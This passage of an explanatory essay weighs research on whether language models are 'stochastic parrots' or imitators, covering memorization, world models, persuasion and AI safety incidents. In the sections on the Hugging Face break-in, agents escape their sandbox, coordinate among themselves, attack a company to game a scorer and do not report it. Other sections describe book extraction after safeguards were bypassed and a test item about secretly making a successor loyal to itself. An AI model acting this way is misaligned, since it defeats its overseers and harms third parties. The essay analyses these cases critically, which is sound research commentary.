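$$p = p(x_{51}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{50})\times p(x_{52}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{51})\times\dots\times p(x_{100}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{99})$$

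Because these probabilities are multiplied, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Most sentences can continue in many ways, so a model should rarely assign such high probabilities to text it has not stored. To check this, they ran the same procedure on four books published after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold. In one of these books, no other passage had a probability above one in 10¹⁵.

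Most of the models memorized very little of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table gives the share of each of two books that fell within at least one memorized continuation. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the developer of Llama.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *p* at least 1% | The same book, *p* at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* at least 1% |
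|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but a low average can hide the near-complete storage of a particular book. Cooper and colleagues gave the model the opening characters of the first Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. Their only further help was to add chapter headings where the model tried to stop. It produced almost the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

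Llama 3.1 70B had only been pretrained. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on four commercial systems in August and September 2025, supplying the start of the book and asking for the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the same Harry Potter book in long, nearly exact stretches. The other two systems refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less, but the successes show that further training after pretraining does not necessarily erase stored text.

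Reciting a novel isn't what a person would do, either, since hardly anyone could supply 300 pages from the first few words. The training loss rewards a model for predicting a widely copied text exactly, whether or not a person could memorize it. Verbatim recall is therefore one ability in which a pure predictor can already exceed the people it learned from.

### How short is a copied piece?

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose. They reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books left out of the fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers the method behind this figure invalid.

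The figure counts any run of five or more words that matches the book, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words, because a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can turn up by chance. The prompts also summarized each passage in its original order, so a capable model could rebuild a short phrase from words in the prompt without having stored the book. Cooper wanted the same measurement on books published after the models were trained.

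Liu and colleagues compared their results with matches to unrelated books and found those matches much less common. But that comparison doesn't show how many phrases a model could rebuild from a summary of the right book. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matching words fell in runs of five to nine words. Their longest single passages, at over 460 words, are harder to explain as rebuilt from a summary, and Cooper accepts passages of hundreds of words as genuine reproduction.

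This dispute also matters for the parrot description, which says that models stitch together sequences they have observed. If a sequence can be five words long, the description fits nearly everyone who writes English, since most new sentences contain phrases that other people have used. A 37-word minimum fits some model output very well, but that output is copied with little recombination. Counting matches can't explain how a model produces the rest of its text, so researchers have to study how the model works inside.

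### A board inside the network

The best-known experiment of this kind is from 2022 and uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colors, which depend on the whole game so far.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information that there was a board, that squares had neighbors or that discs had colors. On games it had not seen, the model's most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers removed every game that began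 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained the model again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for the board inside Othello-GPT by training a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe was attached to an untrained network. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted signals got more than 20% wrong, so the model did represent the board, but not in a form that the simpler probe could read accurately.

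A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the internal board and checked how the predicted moves changed. In one example, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe read square E6 as black instead of white, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relied on this board, it should now favor moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

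The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The researchers counted the moves it wrongly included or left out, judged against that board, in 1,000 positions. It averaged 0.12 errors per position after they changed the network, compared with 2.68 when they left it unchanged. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Records of legal games can't show what follows from an impossible position, so the model can't have retrieved the answers from them.

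In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the search for an internal representation of the Othello board in seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the layout with up to 99% accuracy.

These results are strong evidence against the 2021 paper's claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, if that claim is about what text prediction can produce. They are much weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument. A list of Othello moves contains enough information for a short program to work out the whole board, while a restaurant review doesn't determine what the meal tasted like. Like the octopus on the telegraph cable, Othello-GPT could also follow a game perfectly without anything to connect its squares to a wooden board.

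### Good predictions from a bad map

A system can name legal moves nearly all the time without any information about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full before the end of the game.

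Vafa and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition for worlds with a fixed set of states and rules. A model has recovered such a world if

$$L^{m}(s) = L^{W}(q)\quad\text{for every state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to it}$$

Here *L*ᵂ(*q*) is the set of continuations possible in the world from state *q*, and *L*ᵐ(*s*) is the set the model treats as possible after *s*. For a city, the test compares pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same corner, the model should accept exactly the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different corners, it should accept some journeys after one route that it rejects after the other. The model that drops discs at random fails because it treats every position alike.

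The researchers took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, generated turn-by-turn routes through its 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained models to predict the next turn. The models did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to encode the taxi's location. But they did badly on the test that compared routes. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's answers, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The models' ability to find routes also broke down when the researchers added detours.

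This makes probes look less reliable, since a probe could have found a location inside a model whose map made no sense. The evidence from Othello is better because Li and colleagues changed the model's internal board, but they checked only the next move. When Vafa and colleagues applied their test to Othello models, the one trained on random games passed and the one trained on championship games failed. The championship model had much less chance to learn the rules in general, because it had only about 140,000 games to learn from and strong players avoid most legal positions. Human writing is probably more like the championship games, since people write for a purpose and leave most possible sentences unwritten.

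Vafa and others went further in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the movements of planets, which it came to predict accurately, and then tested whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In this law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and falls with the square of the distance *r* between them (*G* is a constant). The researchers gave the model a small amount of information about forces and examined how it extrapolated, on the theory that this reveals its underlying assumptions about the world. The formula that best described its answers was a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a model the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear.

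A model can fail this test without being a mere table of sequences. Johannes Kepler would have failed it too, though he described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. But the results still matter in practice. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports that models that scored higher on this kind of test performed better when researchers fine-tuned them for related tasks.

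The taxi models count against the hope that a good enough imitator would also handle somewhat unfamiliar situations as a person would. A taxi driver who finds a road closed takes another street. Although the models were trained on generated routes rather than drivers' own choices, nearly all their turns on ordinary trips were possible. They still went wrong on detours, and their performance on ordinary trips gave no warning of this.

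### Languages nobody speaks

Othello and taxi routes are far simpler than human language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested language models on language itself. They define the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis as the view that patterns on the surface of text, such as which tokens occur near each other and which word orders are common, can ultimately explain all of a model's behavior. This resembles the claim that models are large tables of which word follows which. Zimmerman and colleagues say they are testing what people often take the label "stochastic parrot" to imply, not the label itself.

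The researchers described an invented language in ordinary English, gave no examples of it, and asked the models for text in which familiar patterns would usually be wrong. They collected 50 outputs per task from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which wrote out its reasoning first. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

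The simplest task used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the baseline, the model wrote an ordinary English story. In another version, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English. In the last, it gave the same list and described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, in which the model was to write. If models merely echoed what was in their prompts, the last two versions would have given similar results. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list:

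| Model | English story | English story, list in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's low figure with reasoning is mostly an artifact of its reasoning in English. When the researchers removed the reasoning from its output, the share rose to 62.9%. Llama's result for the new language was not reliably different from its result when it had only seen the list. Seeing the list made the rare pairs somewhat more common for every model, even in an ordinary English story, so the models do echo the list, but this explains little of the difference in the other four rows.

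In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings. When the prompt emphasized that the added verb should be unrelated and feel random, all the models chose less similar verbs but marked fewer of them correctly.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In the easier task, the first system marks past, present and future with the endings *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz*, while the second uses *-jx*, *-kz* and *-qw*, so copying an ending would change the tense. The harder task had about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means an answer's character sequences match the key, the median score was 0.65 for reasoning Qwen, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally got the translation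 exactly right.

An exact translation is hard to explain by surface patterns, since the rules make the familiar continuation wrong at almost every step. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models sometimes act on the content of an instruction, though they do not claim that this amounts to human understanding. Their conclusion is convincing for the models that succeeded. They also claim that the strong hypothesis fails even for base models, which have had no training after pretraining, but this is much less convincing. Llama, their base model, was the most like the systems the 2021 paper described, and it gave the weakest results. It beat random strings on the easier translation, but an answer might do that just by sharing characters with the prompt. The study is also only the first half of a preprint.

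The steep fall in scores on the harder translation suggests that the models still rely on familiar forms. A person would find that task slow and irritating, but would probably not go from doing well to failing almost completely just because the answer used digits and punctuation marks.

### From "Three plus five equals" to research mathematics

Bender and Koller made the concrete prediction that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". This was a poor test, because "three plus five equals eight" must be somewhere on the web, and a table of past text could return it. Adding two ten-digit numbers is a better test. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such problems, far more than the trillions of tokens in training text, so a model that reliably gets them right must be calculating. GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, could already add two-digit numbers in 2020, although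 it got 1241 × 123 wrong.

Models have since solved problems much harder than sums. Tier 4 is the hardest, research-level part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

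The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a revised set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some correct early answers may have been marked wrong because the official answers were wrong. But such errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best early model had solved all of them, its score would have been only about 47%.

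It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from imitation, because a test score measures the finished system. It doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, which can reward any answer that passes a program's check for correctness.

Reinforcement learning still needs something to reward. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 20,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

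$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 86\%$$

and training can then make that kind of solution more common. If the model succeeded only once in a trillion attempts, the same 20,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail, and training would have nothing to build on. In the successful case, imitation alone solves the problem 0.01% of the time, but the later training would not have worked without it. It makes little sense to say that imitation deserves some exact percentage of the credit when both stages are necessary.

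Models in July 2025 had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people cannot have written that much more research mathematics in the next 14 months. So new human writing is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Larger models may have learned more from the same text, and longer reasoning or text written by other models may also have helped. But as rewarded solutions become more common, the model increasingly learns from its own solutions, and after many rounds the best of them may resemble nothing in the human text it started from.

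A defender of Bender and Koller can correctly reply that they wrote about pure language models and that Astra isn't one. But then we can no longer use their argument to judge what current systems can do. The argument for safe imitation has the same limit, because it doesn't cover a model that developers have rewarded for results.

### A training task or a mechanism

Readers of The Argument's article on the parrot label objected that further training only adds layers to a machine that still basically predicts the next token. Scott Alexander replied in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

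Alexander compares a model's history to a person's. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a math problem isn't thinking about having children. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns largely by predicting what it will sense next and correcting itself when it is wrong. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once she has learned it, she just adds. AI companies correspond to evolution in this comparison, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. Either kind of prediction can produce any mechanism that happens to predict well.

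His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line and compare that count with the line's usual width. Claude represents the count as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and compares two counts by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. Using a separate internal signal for every possible count would take about 100 signals, while a single signal that grew with the count would be too imprecise. Predicting a line break is a pure case of next-token prediction, but the mechanism doesn't look like a list of which token usually follows which.

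Alexander is right that the training task does not settle the mechanism, but that also means the task can't show that the mechanism is a good one. His argument therefore doesn't support his claim that the inside of a model probably looks like "a world-model, the same as yours". The taxi models also learned by next-token prediction, and they ended up with an impossible map of Manhattan. Line breaks are a feature of text, so Claude's method for predicting them doesn't show whether it connects words to anything outside text. Alexander leaves the difference between tokens and sense data to a later article, although that difference is central for Bender and Koller. A child who misjudges a step falls over, but a model in pretraining gets no such feedback from the physical world.

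The word "imitator" also describes how a model learned. We can't infer from the training task that a model makes decisions as a person would, or that it shuffles phrases.

### Which versions survive

Each result is a problem for some versions of the two readings and leaves others alone:

| Result | Version of the parrot reading it weakens | Version of the imitator reading it weakens |
|---|---|---|
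| Models reproduce some whole books (Cooper and colleagues; Ahmed and colleagues) | Output is always a new mixture of fragments | A model only does what a human writer could do |
| Changing an internal board changes the moves (Li and colleagues) | Text prediction can teach only which token follows which | What a model learns to imitate must be a person, since no person played these 20 million games |
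| Accurate models of streets and orbits have incoherent maps or laws (Vafa and colleagues; *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) | Very little, except that finding short routes takes more than repeating them | A model that copies its training examples well will also cope with unfamiliar situations |
| Some models follow the rules of invented languages (Zimmerman and colleagues) | Surface patterns explain everything that current chatbots do | A prompt can call up any speaker it describes, since most models failed the harder translation |
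| FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 97.6% | Competence is a surface effect that fails on hard new problems | Models that began as imitators will stay near ordinary human ability after further training |

The five experiments don't refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because none of them tested whether a model connects words to things outside language. They also don't refute the claim that a perfect imitator of a decent person would be safe, because none of the models was a perfect imitator of such a person.

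## Which of the predicted dangers have appeared?

Researchers have confirmed the 2021 paper's warning that models can leak memorized text, and *TruthfulQA* showed that models repeat popular myths as well as prejudices. The paper's expectations about bias in decisions, misplaced trust and energy use are harder to check. Alignment researchers mostly worried about systems more capable than any that existed when they wrote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which gave those researchers a real case to examine.

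### Bias after 2021

Bender and colleagues expected biased systems to sort people who would never see the output. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hofmann and others studied such decisions and found that prejudice about how people speak carried over into a model's judgements of them. Dialect bias is hard to remove from training text because a passage can reveal a writer's background without mentioning race. A filter that looks for slurs, like the list of about 400 "bad" words, would find nothing to delete in such a passage.

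That study tested models from early 2024, which developers have since replaced. Later tests, such as the one Omar and colleagues ran with emergency cases, still show bias.

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) tested whether models reduce the world's moral views to one. He used a psychological questionnaire with 36 statements on matters such as loyalty, authority and fairness. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale. Münker told six open models to answer as someone from each of 19 cultures, ran each combination of model and culture 50 times, and compared the results with people's answers.

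People from different cultures differed most on authority, loyalty and purity. The smaller Llama model gave answers closer to the middle of the scale and barely distinguished between cultures on authority and loyalty. The smaller Mistral model's answers were consistently far from people's, and its answers to 34 of the 36 statements did not differ reliably between cultures. Münker's conclusion that models systematically flatten moral differences is too broad, because the smaller Qwen model's answers differed reliably between cultures on all but two statements.

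Larger models did not consistently match people's answers better. The large Mistral model came much closer than the small one, but with Qwen the small model came closer. This partly supports the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which argued that size does not guarantee diversity. The support is only partial because that argument was about the amount of training text, while Münker compared models by their number of parameters.

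His distance figures are useful only for comparing models and cultures with each other. One model's average distance from the human answers for Japan was 4.335, but two answers on a five-point scale can't be more than 4 apart, so the figures must be on some other scale. All the models did badly on Japan. Several did well on Belgium, but the small Qwen model also came very close to South African answers, so the results don't divide neatly between Western countries and the rest.

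Münker suggests that models may struggle with moral intuitions because they have no bodies and no lived experience. But this doesn't explain why the small Mistral model's average distance from people was more than four times the small Qwen model's, since neither has a body. Differences in their training are a more likely reason.

Both readings of language models predict failures like these. A system that joins word sequences would repeat whatever its training text most often says about Japan. A system that imitates speakers could portray a Japanese respondent only as well as its training text allowed, and if foreigners wrote much of that text, the portrayal would reflect how foreigners see Japanese people. Münker's results can't show which of these happened.

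### Energy

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Only part of this went to AI, because data centers also run websites, stream video and store companies' records. The total is therefore an upper limit on the electricity AI used there.

It also can't confirm the 2021 paper's calculations, which were about single training procedures. The paper's question about who suffers from the emissions needs different evidence, such as where the power comes from and who lives near the power stations or the rising sea.

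Energy use can't help to decide between the two readings, since it doesn't depend on whether a model understands anything.

### Persuasion

Bender and colleagues also worried that readers would trust fluent text because they assumed somebody meant it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far such text can change people's minds, using four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade them. Half of the conversations in the first experiment lasted at least 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

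The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on ratings, in points | How much further AI moved ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

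The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations. They did not improve significantly, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate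 claims.

This result bears on the human-level ceiling. At a human pace, the AI argued about as well as very good human debaters, and its advantage came from producing more material. Cohen had expected much the same of copies that think faster than the people they imitate. But these systems had training beyond imitation, so the experiment can't show where their skill came from. The result is also compatible with the parrot description, since a system that produced plausible claims with no regard for their truth might do well by this measure.

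Whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also contributed as much as true ones to participants' sense of having learned a lot. This supports the worry about misplaced trust. However, Hackenburg and colleagues report the result for their persuaders in general, and people may be just as bad at checking what a human stranger tells them in a quick chat.

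The experiment gives less support to the idea that machine text persuades because it seems human. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. The slowed-down AI also gave them less information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeming human.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a company that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

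These persuasive effects faded over time. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

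The experiments measured the ability to persuade people, and persuading them to give to charity is a harmless use of it. Extremists could use the same ability to recruit people, a danger described in the 2021 paper. An AI system could also use it to influence the people responsible for checking the system, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. The study doesn't show that either has happened.

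### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems. Agents are language models that use a computer to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI intended these agents to work separately and without access to outside systems, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

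The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which is the main evidence for the agents' motives.

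METR concludes that the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so the agents could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be completed that way. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to examine the record of their work and reject such answers. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

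Hundreds of the agents attacked a company to get around such a check, but OpenAI had not set one up. The agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

To estimate how common this motive was, METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. For about 60, learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive. These counts are rough, because METR had no time to inspect the classifications in detail and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for its analysis.

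The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered reporting the hacking to a human, and none reported it.

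### Imitation, rewards or supervision?

Some of this conduct looks very human. "Peers doing it" is a familiar excuse that appears many times in the human writing used to train models. The agents also expressed excitement at finding one another and did work that helped other agents but not themselves.

But a typical person faced with an impossible exam question would complain or give up, and very few would break into a company. A model that faithfully imitated ordinary test-takers would therefore be unlikely to do what these agents did, although one that imitated criminal hackers might. The agents also showed little of the drive for self-preservation that Bengio and his co-authors feared a model would copy from people. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts or end their runs, because the results would help the other agents. One hesitated, writing that the step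 was irreversible, but seems to have agreed after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

Reinforcement learning better explains what the agents were trying to do. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained this model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI writes elsewhere that the model came from reinforcement learning runs begun in May and June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the technical report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

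Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents' conduct as an extended form of reward hacking, the known tendency of reinforcement learning to produce systems that get a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from the hardest 22%, as one would expect if they turned to cheating where honest work was failing.

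The training also weakens the evidence for imitation. If OpenAI rewarded agents for working together, their loyalty to "peers" may come more from those rewards than from anything people wrote. One of the researchers METR spoke to suggested that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed each other's requests. The two causes can't be told apart from the transcripts alone, because either may lead an agent to write the same sentence.

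The attack could grow so large because of how OpenAI handled the test. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The Next Web reports that a team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

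Running so many agents makes rare behavior likely. Suppose that only one agent in a thousand would take a certain harmful first step by itself. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one takes it is

$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 70\%$$

The agents were not independent, either. Once one of them had found and shared working login details, the others did not need to find their own. The number and speed of the agents helped the attackers, whereas Cohen had hoped that large numbers of fast copies would protect people.

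Poor supervision explains why the agents had the opportunity, but it explains much less about why they tried to use it. Still, the poor supervision supports the 2021 paper's emphasis on accountability, because OpenAI could have stopped the test in June without settling whether its models understood anything.

The incident is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the parrot description. According to OpenAI, the agents found and exploited previously unknown security flaws, so there was no description of those flaws to copy. The agents also sent requests that other agents carried out. One can still deny that their messages had communicative intent in Bender and Koller's sense, but the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way. The paper's definition of a stochastic parrot is still defensible only because it doesn't cover these agents, which had learned a great deal from rewards.

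For the same reason, the attack doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation is safe, and they could count it as support for their warning about reinforcement learning agents. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training. It had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether misbehavior could be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

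### What models read about AI

A model's training text includes novels about machines that turn on their makers and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. A model told that it is an AI might treat these as a guide to how it should act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on collections of text that differed only in their material about AI.

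The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents included news reports, lectures and science fiction.

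The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one of them, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. For about two-thirds of the questions, the invented documents described similar situations. The researchers wrote no documents for the rest, to see whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

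| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues see this as evidence that descriptions of AI can be self-fulfilling. Their evidence is stronger for good behavior than for bad. They presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would choose the bad action 50% of the time. Scores of 45% and 51% are close to that and may reflect a lack of preference more than a tendency to misbehave. The added bad examples also had no effect on questions without matching documents. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. The scores of 9% and 6% are far too low to come from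 guessing.

The benefit of good examples persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way, on sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that encouraged good behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. Oddly, the model that had seen extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training may correct a behavior more easily when a model has already learned to represent it clearly.

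Adding good examples lowered average scores on ordinary tests of ability by up to four percentage points. The test of behavior has more serious limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task. The models tested were too weak for such tasks, and none had been trained with the kind of reinforcement learning used for OpenAI's agents.

The experiment still connects the two sides' concerns. Bender and colleagues described how a model comes to portray a group the way its training text does. Here the group is AI systems, and the model is told that it is one. Like the experts' phrase in the ten-writer example, the words "You are an AI assistant" change which kind of speaker the model predicts. If most such speakers in its training text lie to avoid being switched off, the most likely continuation is a lie. The training text can therefore shape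 what a model does as well as what it says about other people, and a developer who checks the text only for slurs and stereotypes will miss part of the problem.

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, but they did not test whether this holds for prejudice against people, and it may not. Their invented documents showed machines deliberately choosing between right and wrong, often with the reasons for the choice. A stereotype about a dialect is seldom spelled out that way, so it is less clear what a good example would contain.

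Their results fit both readings. The models may have learned that words about AI tend to occur with words about honesty, or they may have learned what sort of character an AI assistant is and predicted its choices. They also improved on questions without matching documents, so they weren't just copying particular passages, but those questions covered the same themes as the others and probably shared much of their vocabulary. A better test would describe the good action in the language that the documents used for bad AI systems, and the bad action in the language they used for good ones. A model that had learned only word associations should then choose the bad action.

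A similar experiment could help explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm", which sounds like science fiction but could just as well be a plain description of a thousand programs working together. Researchers could take two models trained on different text about AI, give them the same reinforcement learning, and then test them on the same impossible tasks in a secure environment. If both cheated equally often, the rewards would be the more likely cause. If the model trained on text about well-behaved machines cheated less, then what people write about AI would still affect a model's behavior after training that rewards success.

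## Which side was accused of hype, and was the charge fair?

It is hard to describe the attack on Hugging Face without writing that the agents agreed, hesitated or kept promises. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors object to such language because it makes software sound like a person and draws attention away from the company that runs it. They regard much of the talk about advanced AI as hype. In 2021 Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, accused other researchers of what he called underclaiming, describing systems as less capable than they are. One of his examples came from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

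### The reply to the pause letter

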